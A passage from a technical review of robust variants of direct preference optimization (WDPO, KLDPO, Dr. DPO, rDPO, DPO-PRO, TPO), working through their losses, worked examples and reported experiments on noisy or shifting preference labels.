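In the four-pair example, suppose that each margin falls by exactly 2 per unit of distance. At ρ = 0.1, the approximation gives 0.900 and the true robust loss is about 0.903. At ρ = 2, the approximation gives 2.89, but the true robust loss is at least 3.60, the loss from moving every pair a distance of 2. So the penalty understates the increase in loss from a large shift, here by at least a quarter.

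The earlier paper *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) bounds the error at any fixed radius ρ. For smooth losses, the error is at most ρ² times an upper limit on how fast the input gradient changes. There is no obvious way to obtain a useful value of that limit for a language model.

The same paper shows that the penalty is exact at every radius for a linear classifier with the logistic loss, p = 1 and fixed labels. The robust loss then equals the ordinary loss plus ρ times the norm of the weights. If both the trained and the reference policy are log-linear, with parameters θ and θ₀, and the ground metric is the distance between feature vectors, the penalty for DPO would be ρβ‖θ − θ₀‖. But the proof moves a tiny share of the probability arbitrarily far, to feature vectors that no text produces. This requires an unbounded feature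 space, and Xu and colleagues assume bounded features. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) gives further conditions under which the worst-case loss equals its regularized counterpart, as well as upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss.

### What the code computes

Tokens are integers, and a loss has no gradient with respect to an integer. Xu and colleagues therefore differentiate with respect to the output of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector of numbers. One training step of WDPO looks like this:

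1. Convert the tokens of the prompt and both responses into embedding vectors, and compute the DPO loss of each pair.
2. Compute the gradient of each loss with respect to the embedding vectors.
3. Square the size of that gradient, multiply it by a constant ρ₀, and add it to the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to the model's parameters, and take a step.

The gradient in step 4 has to pass through the gradient from step 2, so it involves second derivatives, which is why WDPO takes more computation than KLDPO.

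Step 3 omits the square root that the formula above takes over the mean of the squared gradients. As with KLDPO's weights, Xu and colleagues found the penalty too noisy when each processor averages over its own few pairs. Taking the root on each processor and then averaging the results also makes the penalty too small. With one pair per processor, the four pairs above would give an average norm of 0.85 instead of the root mean square of 1.05. Without the root, the penalty is a plain sum over pairs, so it doesn't matter how the run divides them among processors.

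Xu and colleagues justify dropping the root by noting that √x < x for x > 1, so the penalty without the root is an upper bound on the one with it. For x below 1 the inequality reverses, and the penalty becomes too weak. Dropping the root triples the penalty if the root mean square gradient is 3, but divides it by 10 if the root mean square gradient is 0.1. With β = 0.01, as in the LLaMA runs, and margins near zero, gᵢ is about 0.005 times the gradient of h, so x exceeds 1 only if that gradient is larger than about 200. This is possible because h sums the log-probabilities of hundreds of tokens, but the description of the implementation doesn't include a typical value.

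A better justification for penalizing ρ₀ times the mean squared gradient is that the same term results from penalizing movement at a constant rate λ = 1/(4ρ₀) instead of limiting the total. With λ fixed, the one-line problem above gives a mean of gᵢ²/(4λ), which equals that term. Gao and colleagues note that earlier work had also linked this penalized version of the problem to regularization. At the published settings of ρ₀ = 0.005 and 0.01, λ is 50 and 25. KLDPO makes the same substitution by fixing τ, and in both cases the implied radius can vary. Here it is 2ρ₀ times the root mean square gradient, so it shrinks as the model becomes less sensitive to its input. A reported ρ₀ is therefore not a radius, and two runs with the same ρ₀ can guard against shifts of different sizes.

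### What a small change to an embedding corresponds to

Training on slightly altered inputs is common in image recognition, where an image with every pixel changed a little is still an image. But a vector close to the embedding of "rest" usually doesn't correspond to any token, so the altered examples that WDPO's penalty is based on are mostly not sentences.

This also matters for the theorem, because Gao and colleagues define the slope of a loss on spaces "without isolated points", where every point has others arbitrarily close to it. Every text is an isolated point, because the nearest different text is some minimum distance away. Suppose that swapping one token moves a text a distance of at least 1. Within a W₂ radius of 0.1, a plan restricted to real texts can then alter at most 1% of the pairs, and halving the radius cuts that share to a quarter. For small radii, the true increase in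 loss over real texts is therefore of order ρ², the same order as the remainder that the approximation discards. If ρ = 1/√n, the radius allows at most one swapped token in one pair, whatever the size of the dataset. So the gradient penalty comes entirely from the continuous space around real texts.

The embedding gradient also misses part of the effect of changing a response. Each response token has two roles in log π(y|x). It is a target the model has to predict, and it is context for the tokens after it. Perturbing a token's embedding changes only the context, while the targets remain the original tokens. The last token's embedding adds nothing to the penalty because no later token depends on it, although the token still counts as a target. WDPO therefore penalizes sensitivity to changes in the context that the response provides.

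The gap h compares the trained model with the reference policy, and both take the same text as input. The two are identical at the start of training, so h is zero for every text and the loss is log 2 everywhere. No alteration could raise the loss, so the penalty should also be zero. But if the code differentiates only through the trained model's embeddings, the penalty is positive from the first step. It is unclear from the description whether the code does this.

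Distances between embeddings also depend on the model. If one model stores its embeddings at ten times the scale of another and divides by ten in the next layer, the two compute the same function, but the first model's squared gradient is 100 times smaller. Xu and colleagues used ρ₀ = 0.005 for both the 1-billion and the 3-billion-parameter model, though the value may not mean the same thing in both.

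The penalty may still be useful, because words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. A model whose preferences vary little around a sentence may therefore also change less when a user picks a synonym. This is an empirical argument for WDPO as a smoothing method. It doesn't follow from a worst case over a set of possible datasets, which the convergence theorem for WDPO also assumes.

### Which texts should be near each other?

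Zhu and colleagues say a mis-specified ground cost is one reason an optimal transport method can fail. They suggest matching the cost to the task, for example by using route distance for navigation. For text, there are at least three alternatives to token embeddings, and each yields a different Wasserstein ball.

Edit distance counts the words or tokens that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The resulting ball contains only real strings and suits typos and dropped words. But "take this with food" is one edit from "take this without food" and several edits from "eat something when you take this". Sentence embeddings, in which a separate model maps a whole text to one vector, would probably bring the paraphrase closer. They may also keep the "with" and "without" sentences close together, since both concern the same topic, and the separate model's errors become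 errors in the ball. A metric based on meaning would put paraphrases close together and texts with different content far apart. This is the closest to what a trainer wants when users phrase things differently, but it needs a reliable way to judge meaning, and mistakes in those judgments would again affect the worst case.

Altering a preference pair can make its label wrong, because the label records a judgment about the original responses. If the inner maximization changes "with" to "without" in the preferred response and keeps the label, the ball contains an example in which a person supposedly preferred harmful advice, and training on the worst case pushes the model to prefer it. A good metric should therefore assign a large distance to changes that would alter the judgment, but neither edit distance nor distance between token embeddings does this. Changing the prompt can cause the same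 problem, since the better answer to one question may be the worse answer to another.

The trainer also has to choose how much a change to each part of the example counts toward the distance. If changes to responses and labels have infinite weight, only the prompts can vary within the ball. Jian and Yang take this approach in TPO to handle shifts in prompts.

### The price of a flipped label

The shift that motivated Xu and colleagues is a change in labels. Users in deployment see the same two answers about stress at work but choose the other one. Whether a Wasserstein ball contains this shift depends on the distance assigned to flipping a label.

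Gao and colleagues (2017) make the cost of changing a label infinite for classification, which they consider reasonable for image datasets with correct labels. They note that their equivalence fails once labels are uncertain, although the problem remains solvable for the linear models they study. WDPO's code implicitly makes the same choice, because it takes gradients with respect to the embeddings but not the label. Its penalty therefore doesn't measure how much the loss would rise if more people preferred the other answer, and any advantage WDPO shows under a simulated preference shift must come from a less direct effect, such as general smoothing.

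(Strictly speaking, an infinite label cost doesn't rule flips out. Exchanging the two responses while keeping the label has the same effect as flipping it, so a metric that allows responses to change puts a finite price on a flip. For two similar responses that price is low, but the small moves behind the gradient penalty don't reach it.)

When prompts and responses stay fixed and flipping a label counts as a finite distance κ, the worst-case loss has a simple formula. Flipping the label of a pair with margin m changes its loss from log(1 + e^(−m)) to log(1 + e^m), a difference of exactly m. With p = 1, the budget ρ allows flipping a share s = ρ/κ of the labels, so the worst case flips the pairs with the largest positive margins. In the four-pair example with s = 0.25, it flips the pair with margin 3, and the average loss rises from 0.80 to 1.55.

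This worst case penalizes confidence, even when all the labels agree. It is nearly the opposite of KLDPO's, which puts weight on the pairs that the model orders badly. If every pair has the same margin m, the robust loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) + s·m, which is smallest where σ(m) = 1 − s. For s = 0.1 the margin stops at 2.2, whereas under ordinary DPO it would grow without limit. A trainer who expects a tenth of future users to disagree with the annotators gets a model that allows for that disagreement, but its preferences are also weaker on questions where everyone agrees. The formula can't distinguish the two kinds of question, because κ is the same whether a label reflects a minority's view or an annotator's mistake.

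## Discounting pairs that are probably mislabeled

Annotators misread prompts, skim long answers and click the wrong button. If a mistake of this kind explains why the model orders a pair badly, KLDPO's extra weight on that pair teaches the model the mistake. A short calculation makes the case for discounting such pairs instead. Suppose each label has an independent chance ε of being wrong, and the model's probabilities match what people really prefer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label on a pair with margin m is an error is

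ε·σ(−m) / [ε·σ(−m) + (1 − ε)·σ(m)].

With ε = 10%, the probability that a label is wrong is about 0.5% at a margin of 3, 10% at 0, 45% at −2 and 94% at −5. So a label to which the model gives a very low probability is probably wrong. This argument fails if the model's probabilities reflect only the majority's taste, because then a correct label from someone in the minority can get an equally low probability.

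Classical robust statistics works on the same principle. According to *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024), its standard advice, which dates to Peter Huber's 1981 work, is to remove or at least suppress samples that an adversary may have added. Worst-case training instead emphasizes those samples.

### The Dr. DPO loss

Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise in preference data. Pointwise noise consists of poor responses, such as a movie review full of meaningless chatter. Pairwise noise consists of wrong rankings, where the label puts the worse of two reviews first. They argue that ordinary DPO already copes with pointwise noise, because it searches within a robustness radius around the reference policy that grows as β shrinks, and they designed Dr. DPO to handle pairwise noise. Its loss is

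−β′ log E[exp(log σ(m)/β′)] = −β′ log E[σ(m)^(1/β′)],

where E is the average over the dataset, or over the batch in practice. The new parameter β′ is separate from β. As β′ grows, the loss approaches ordinary DPO's. The gradient gives each pair a weight proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′), so the pairs that the model already orders correctly get the most weight. The change takes one extra line of code, and Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 as the default.

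This is KLDPO's expression τ log E[exp(l/τ)] with τ replaced by −β′. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) treats both versions as one family of losses with a single tilt parameter. A positive tilt emphasizes high losses, which helps with imbalanced classes, and a negative tilt suppresses them, which helps with noisy data.

The table shows what happens to the four pairs from the earlier examples at β′ = 1. Both push columns use weights scaled to average 1.

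| Margin m | Weight in Dr. DPO | Push in DPO | Push in Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

Dr. DPO gives the pair with margin −2 a twentieth of the weight, while KLDPO gives it nearly two thirds. Before scaling, the push is σ(m)^(1/β′) · σ(−m), which is largest at m = −ln β′. At β′ = 1 that is a margin of 0, so the model learns most from pairs whose labels it gives a probability of one half. At a margin of −10 the push is about 0.00005, while DPO's is almost 1. Dr. DPO therefore practically ignores a pair once the model gives its label a low enough probability.

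At the start of training, every margin is 0 and every pair has the same weight, so Dr. DPO cannot identify mislabeled pairs. It relies on the model learning a pattern from the correctly labeled pairs that conflicts with the wrong labels. If the model memorizes each pair separately before it learns such a pattern, all the margins rise together and the weights stay nearly equal.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, dispute that Dr. DPO ignores such pairs. They require that the influence of a flipped label fall to zero as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong, and state that no existing DPO variant meets this requirement. This is clearly right for ordinary DPO, whose push approaches 1. It is hard to reconcile with the gradient that Wu and colleagues derive for Dr. DPO, which has a factor σ(m)^(1/β′)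 that goes to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues' own method, Hölder-DPO, meets the requirement because of a factor σ(m)^γ, which is the same factor with γ = 1/β′.

### A best case under the name of a worst case

The inner problem of Dr. DPO is to maximize the average of log σ(m) over datasets within a KL ball. Since log σ(m) is the negative of the DPO loss, this finds the dataset on which the model's loss is lowest. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) calls this approach distributionally favorable optimization and lists it as the opposite of worst-case training, although Wu and colleagues present Dr. DPO as training against "worst-case pairwise scenarios".

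In Wu and colleagues' toy example, a correctly labeled pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped pair has −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the correct pair gets a weight of about 2 and the flipped pair about 0, which raises the total from −1.1 to −0.2. They say these weights qualify as a worst-case distribution, but the worst case with the same budget would have the weights reversed, for a total of −2.0.

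On the four pairs, Dr. DPO's loss is 0.55, against 0.80 for ordinary DPO. It can never exceed ordinary DPO's loss, which is the average over the pairs, because the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. A worst-case loss can never be below that average. The 0.55 is the sum of 0.38, the lowest average loss that any reweighting within a KL divergence of 0.17 can reach, and β′ times that divergence.

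Wu and colleagues support the method with a theorem that they describe as an upper bound on the loss under an ideal, correctly ranked dataset. But the proof puts an upper bound on the average log-likelihood, and an upper bound on the log-likelihood is a lower bound on the loss. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a high loss on that dataset.

None of this makes the method a bad one. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* calls the optimistic formulation "antithetical to a robust formulation" and says that the arguments for it rest on its resemblance to established robust procedures rather than on first principles. For Dr. DPO at the default setting, though, there is a direct argument. Minimizing −log E[σ(m)] is the same as minimizing the average of σ(−m), a loss that lies between 0 and 1 for every pair. If each label flips with probability ε, the expected loss on a pair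 becomes

(1 − ε)·σ(−m) + ε·σ(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(−m).

Random label flips shrink the loss and shift it by a constant, but the same model minimizes it for any flip rate ε below one half. With enough data, the flips therefore don't change what the model learns, and the trainer doesn't need to know how many there are.

This works because the loss for a label and the loss for its opposite always add up to the same number. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses of this type and extends the result to flips that favor one side. Suppose annotators tend to pick whichever response appears first. The order of the two responses is arbitrary, so swapping them turns these errors into symmetric flips at an average rate. A bias toward longer answers doesn't average out this way, because it depends on the responses themselves.

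### Tests with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data with the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 40% of the training pairs, chosen at random, then trained for one epoch with β = 0.1 and β′ = 1. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the trained model assigns the preferred response the higher implicit reward.

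| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO is more accurate than DPO at every noise level. But its accuracy falls by 7.4 points between no flips and 40% flips, almost as much as DPO's 8.4, so most of its lead exists without added noise. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the original dataset contains wrong labels, which may be true. But Dr. DPO could gain even on clean data, because the accuracy measure counts only which response ranks higher, and the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 optimizes for exactly that.

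The other main measure is the win rate, the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to the preferred answer in the dataset. When 40% of the labels are flipped, DPO's win rate drops from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rises from 56.7% to 61.7%. Random label errors should not improve a model, and Dr. DPO's accuracy on test pairs fell over the same range. In a second comparison at a temperature of 0.7, Dr. DPO's win rate again rises with the flips, from 53.6% to 56.7%, and DPO's barely moves, from 48.3% to 48.5%. This suggests that the win rate mostly depends on something other than label quality, and the tables have no error bars to show how much of the difference is chance. Wu and colleagues ruled out the explanation that Dr. DPO wins by moving further from the reference policy, since its KL divergence with 40% flips is 7.96, below DPO's 8.32.

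Dr. DPO also did better than DPO in other tests. On IMDB movie reviews, where a sentiment classifier serves as the true reward, Wu and colleagues report that its rewards were higher and steadier than DPO's, both with no pairs flipped and with 40% flipped. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, Dr. DPO's win rate was 63.7%, against 59.1% for DPO. The gap was largest in summarizing Reddit posts, where Dr. DPO's best win rate was 71.3% and DPO's was 46.7%. But Rafailov and colleagues got about 61% with DPO on that task, so a weak baseline may explain part of the gap.

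When Wu and colleagues masked or replaced 5% to 15% of the tokens instead of flipping labels, Dr. DPO's lead in accuracy shrank to between 0.4 and 1.8 points. That fits how the method works, since it discounts pairs that are probably mislabeled, and damaging the text does not label the worse response as the preferred one.

### Correcting for a known error rate

rDPO keeps every pair at full weight and changes the loss instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips independently with a known probability ε below one half. Write l(m) for the DPO loss log(1 + e^(−m)). The rDPO loss is

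[(1 − ε)·l(m) − ε·l(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

If the true label gives margin m, a flip turns it into −m. Averaging the bracket over the two possibilities gives

(1 − ε)·[(1 − ε)·l(m) − ε·l(−m)] + ε·[(1 − ε)·l(−m) − ε·l(m)] = (1 − 2ε)·l(m),

so the rDPO loss on noisy labels equals, on average, the DPO loss on clean ones.

Since l(−m) − l(m) = m, the formula simplifies to

l(m) − (ε/(1 − 2ε))·m.

The worst case over label flips, described in the previous section, adds a multiple of the margin to the DPO loss, whereas rDPO subtracts a multiple of it. A trainer who uses the worst case expects future users to disagree more than the training labels do, while a trainer who uses rDPO believes that the annotators agreed more than the labels show.

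In the simplified formula, rDPO adds the same push, ε/(1 − 2ε), to every pair, whether its label is right or wrong. The added push is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4, which is twice the largest push that ordinary DPO can exert. Chowdhury and colleagues note that rDPO moves more aggressively than DPO in the wrong direction on a flipped pair, and that the correction works only because correct labels outnumber flipped ones. If each pair has one label and the model can fit each pair separately, the loss has no lower limit, and the constant push keeps widening the margin on both correct and wrong labels.

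The averaging also requires more data. For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO at an error rate of ε needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. The factor is about 1.6 at a 10% error rate and 25 at 40%.

The main test of rDPO used IMDB, where the model had to continue the first 20 tokens of a review in a positive tone. The researchers took 10,000 pairs whose sentiment scores differed clearly and flipped each label with probability 0.4 before training. After 1,000 steps, rDPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean data, while DPO trained on the noisy data reached 0.88. This is close to an ideal case for the method, because every pair had one clearly better answer and the flips were of the kind the theory assumes.

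The true rate of labeling errors in Anthropic's dialogue data is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and used GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, against 45.8% for DPO. Wu and colleagues tested both methods on the same dataset with Pythia, without flipping any labels themselves, and rDPO had a lower win rate than DPO (52.2% against 54.4%).

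### The same dissent, three explanations

Suppose many annotators compared the sympathetic and the practical answer to the question about stress at work, and 80% of the labels favor the sympathetic one. The table shows the probability σ(m) that the model assigns to the sympathetic answer being preferred after training, assuming it can reach any margin. The table also includes conservative DPO (cDPO), Eric Mitchell's earlier remedy, which mixes in the loss for the opposite label with weight ε.

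| Method | Probability for the sympathetic answer |
|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.67 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.74 |
| DPO | 0.80 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.94 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 1 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 1 |

If everyone prefers sympathy and the other 20% of labels are mistakes, the correct probability of preferring sympathy is 1, and KLDPO is furthest from it. If the 20% come from people who want practical steps, and deployment has the same mix, DPO is right. If those people's share grows to 40% in deployment, the correct probability is 0.6, and KLDPO comes closest. The training data are identical in all three cases, so no method that weights pairs by their loss can be right in all of them.

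Dr. DPO gives this result at β′ = 1 because its push, σ(m)·σ(−m), is the same size for a label and its opposite. The more common label therefore decides the outcome, and a majority of 55% would also end at a probability of 1. This makes training immune to random flips, but it also erases the minority's preference. At β′ = 2, the model's preference is still stronger than the annotators', since the margin settles at twice DPO's.

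Jian and Yang classify rDPO and Dr. DPO as robust only to shifts in the labels. They attribute these shifts to noisy feedback or to different preferences within a group, and their own method, TPO, uses one radius for both causes.

Wrong labels can also form a pattern. If annotators consistently prefer the longer answer regardless of its quality, the model learns to prefer longer answers. The biased labels then have low losses and the careful labels that contradict them have high losses, so Dr. DPO discounts the careful ones. Wu and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues used independent random flips in their tests, which can't reveal this failure.

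### Evidence from outside the loss

The most direct way to tell disagreement from error is to ask several people about the same pair. Suppose five annotators label a pair on which everyone agrees, and each makes a mistake 10% of the time. At least two will choose the wrong answer in about 8% of cases. If instead they make no mistakes but 40% of the population prefers the other answer, at least two will choose it in about 66% of cases. Asking the same person twice also helps, because people usually repeat a preference but not a slip. Both methods cost more than collecting a single label. Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that more than 25% of the feedback in Anthropic's dialogue data is inconsistent, but inconsistency between people may be disagreement rather than error.

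Evidence of mislabeling is easier to get from a separate reward model, which filters out suspicious pairs. In a review of this work, *PORT* (2026) objects that such filtering brings back the extra computation and misgeneralization that come with a reward model, and may discard a whole pair when only some of its tokens are corrupted. A reward model trained on the same majority would also reject the same minority labels. The review also lists wDPO, which keeps outlying pairs but limits their influence.

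Hölder-DPO, by Fujisawa and colleagues, needs no second model. After training, it ranks the pairs by the likelihood the model gives their labels and estimates what share of the dataset is mislabeled. Removing the pairs it flagged in Anthropic's dialogue data improved alignment across several training methods. The estimate assumes that a model of the clean data would give flipped labels a likelihood near zero. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a label for the other has a likelihood of 0.4, so the assumption fails on contested questions, where it matters most to distinguish mistakes from minority preferences.

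GAPO, the method in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), measures how fragile a pair's margin is near the current model and reduces the weight of the most fragile pairs. In diagnostic tests, these pairs were more often mislabeled. The tests included label flips that depend on length and create a bias toward shorter answers. GAPO ranked held-out pairs more accurately than the noise-robust methods it was compared with. Fragility is a different signal from the loss, but a rare preference with few similar pairs to support it might also look fragile.

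A dataset can have label errors and also face a later shift, so another approach is to discard the likely errors and then guard against the worst case among the remaining pairs. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that worst-case training was very unstable and did relatively poorly on large real tasks where the mix of subpopulations changed. They traced this partly to outliers. At each update, DORO drops a fixed share of the examples, those the model fits worst, and applies the worst-case weights to the rest.

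A 25% filter removes the pair with margin −2 from the four pairs. KLDPO's weights at τ = 1 for the remaining pairs, with margins 3, 1 and 0, are then 0.24, 0.31 and 0.45. The filter works if mislabeled pairs have higher losses than pairs that express rare preferences. A pair with a loss just below the cutoff gets the largest weight, while one just above it gets none, so a small error in setting the cutoff can move a whole group of pairs from one extreme to the other. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) reports that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its filter can fail even at the simple task of estimating a mean from contaminated data.

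Group labels can also combine the two aims if training down-weights high-loss pairs within each group and up-weights the groups with high losses. Each group then keeps its share of the weight even if the model assigns high loss to all its pairs. But in a minority group, a mislabeled pair marks the majority's answer as preferred, and the model may already favor that answer. If four correct pairs in such a group have a margin of −2 and one mislabeled pair has a margin of 2, Dr. DPO's weights at β′ = 1 give the mislabeled pair 65% of the group's total. The down-weighting within groups therefore has to start before the model has learned to favor the majority's answers, or the model has to be able to identify which group it is answering.

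## Limiting the uncertainty to labels, prompts or groups

A ball around the whole data distribution has one radius for prompts, responses and labels together, so a trainer can't use it to express trust in the prompts but doubt about the labels. The alternative is to decide which part of the data may differ in deployment, define an uncertainty set for that part, and hold the rest fixed.

Kim and colleagues object that a worst case over all parts of the data can favor very unlikely prompts and responses. This applies more to WDPO than to KLDPO, which cannot add new prompts but can give most of the weight to the strangest ones in the data. Kim and colleagues also argue that the full problem is hard to solve, so existing methods replace it with approximations. This is a fair criticism of both methods, because KLDPO fixes its tilt temperature, WDPO fixes its penalty, and neither enforces the radius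 used in its own theory.

### A ball around each pair's label probability

DPO-PRO, the method of Kim and colleagues, needs an estimate q of the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂. Write m for the margin of y₁ over y₂, and l(m) for log(1 + e^(−m)) as before. The average DPO loss on the pair is then q·l(m) + (1 − q)·l(−m). DPO-PRO replaces q with the worst probability p whose χ² (chi-squared) divergence from q is at most ρ. For a choice between two outcomes, this condition is

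(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ,

so p can move away from q by at most √(ρq(1 − q)). Since √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of a single label, √ρ is the number of standard deviations that p may move.

The loss is linear in p, so the worst p lies at one end of the allowed interval. Because l(−m) − l(m) = m, raising p by a small amount lowers the loss by m times that amount. If the model favors y₁, the worst case therefore lowers p as far as the ball allows, and if the model favors y₂, it raises p. Either way the loss grows by the same expression:

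robust loss = q·l(m) + (1 − q)·l(−m) + |m|·√(ρq(1 − q)).

(The formula changes if p would leave the range from 0 to 1. At ρ = 0.1, this happens only when the model favors a response that fewer than 9% of people prefer.)

The penalty grows with the model's confidence |m|. It is largest for evenly contested pairs, where q = 0.5, and zero where everyone agrees. For q above one half, the loss is smallest where

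σ(m) = q − √(ρq(1 − q)),

provided the right-hand side is still above one half. Otherwise the best margin is exactly 0. At ρ = 0.1 this covers every pair with q between about 0.35 and 0.65, so on those pairs the model should keep whatever odds the reference policy gave the two responses.

DPO-PRO finds the worst p without a search, so it adds almost no computation to ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues say the resulting gradient is exact, citing Danskin's theorem. The theorem lets a trainer treat the worst case as a constant when differentiating, as long as the worst case is unique. Their proof overlooks m = 0, where the loss doesn't depend on p and every allowed p is equally bad. All margins start at 0, and those of contested pairs keep returning there, so the gradient on such pairs keeps changing sign. A small learning rate should make this harmless.

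They also call the method much less conservative than optimizing against the worst case over the full distribution. This is correct for the χ² divergence when the two radii are equal. If only the labels change, the divergence of the whole dataset is the average of the pairs' divergences, so a χ² ball of radius ρ around the full distribution contains every distribution that DPO-PRO considers, and others. But trainers tune the radius, and a small ball around the full distribution can be less conservative than DPO-PRO with a large radius.

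### Where the label probabilities come from

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so q is 0 or 1, the penalty vanishes, and DPO-PRO is ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues therefore rely on soft labels. A trainer can get these by averaging the votes of several annotators, asking a language model to judge the same pair repeatedly, using the probabilities that the judge gives to each verdict, or converting a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

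The penalty depends entirely on these estimates, and each has its own errors. If 80% of people prefer one answer, five annotators will all choose it about a third of the time. When they do, DPO-PRO applies no penalty, even though a fifth of the population disagrees. With an automated judge, q measures how consistent the judge is. A judge that always favors the longer answer produces values of q near 1, so DPO-PRO protects least against its mistakes. Protection is also weakest when the annotators agree but a later population does not.

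For binary labels, Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing, which replaces q = 1 with 1 − ε. When m is positive, the robust loss becomes

l(m) + (ε + √(ρε(1 − ε)))·m.

With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the coefficient of m is about 0.12 for every pair. The radius no longer distinguishes contested pairs from clear ones and only increases the amount of smoothing.

*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) addresses the size of the set instead. It builds a set of plausible label distributions for each pair by conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to construct sets that contain the truth with a chosen probability. Training then maximizes the worst-case expected log-likelihood over those sets, and the training pairs need no labels. Conformal guarantees usually assume that the held-out and new data come from the same source, so this approach is better suited to errors in the estimated probabilities than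 to a change of population.

### DPO-PRO's experiments

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs. They took the true preference probability q* of each pair from a reward model and trained on a corrupted version,

q_α = (1 − α)·q* + α·(1 − q*).

The table shows how often the trained model's answer got a higher reward-model score than the preferred answer in the dataset, in percent.

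| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

The DPO-PRO paper says that its method beats the baselines at every noise level on this measure, but the method loses to both at α = 0.3. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Dr. DPO is best at α = 0 and α = 0.3, and DPO-PRO leads only at α = 0.6, with up to 29.0% against 27.0% for DPO.

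The result at α = 0.6 is less impressive than it looks because DPO-PRO wins by learning nothing from reversed labels. Since α is above one half, q_α lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and always favors the less preferred response. A response that everyone prefers, for example, has a training probability of 0.4. At ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO's best margin on all pairs in this range is 0. The tables don't include the model before preference training, so they can't show whether DPO-PRO did better than skipping that step.

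The comparison with Dr. DPO has two further problems. Kim and colleagues' formula for Dr. DPO has the same sign as KLDPO's, which upweights high-loss pairs, so the Dr. DPO row may show results for a different method. They also trained with two pairs per batch on each processor, and a method that reweights pairs within a batch can have little effect with only two.

Their other test concerns a program by ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can also call mothers directly, but only a limited number of times each week. The model had to write a reward function that turns an instruction such as "prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries" into a rule for allocating those calls. The soft labels came from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each of 9,500 pairs of candidate functions ten times. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public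 Health* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, has the same formula and takes its title from this task.

With clean labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons against the functions in the training data and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With labels corrupted at α = 0.3, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Corrupting the labels should not nearly double a method's win rate, and there are no error bars to show how much of the increase is due to chance. The clean result agrees with the theory, which predicts that penalizing confidence hurts performance when the labels are right.

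### A share of flips for every pair

TPO, by Jian and Yang, divides the data into groups. Each group has one uncertainty set for its prompts and another for its labels, and a third set covers the proportions of the groups. The response pairs stay as they are in the dataset. Each set has its own budget, so the inner maximization can be done in steps, first finding the worst label distribution for each pair, then the worst prompts for each group, and then the worst mix of groups.

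The label step needs no soft labels. The dataset says that people prefer y₊ to y₋, and flipping that label has a cost of 1. The Wasserstein distance between the certain label and an uncertain one is then simply the probability ε of a flip, and the ball contains every ε up to ρ. For a given ε the average loss is

(1 − ε)·l(m) + ε·l(−m) = l(m) + ε·m.

If m is positive, the worst case is ε = ρ, and if m is negative, it is ε = 0. The robust loss is therefore

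l(m) + ρ·max(m, 0).

Here each pair has its own budget for label flips. In the worst case described with Wasserstein balls, all pairs shared one budget, and the flips went to the pairs with the largest margins. For the four pairs with margins 3, 1, 0 and −2, a budget of 0.25 for each pair raises the average loss from 0.80 to 1.05, while a shared budget of 0.25 raises it to 1.55.

As with the shared budget, the best margin is finite. For positive m the slope of the loss is ρ − σ(−m), which is zero at

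m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ).

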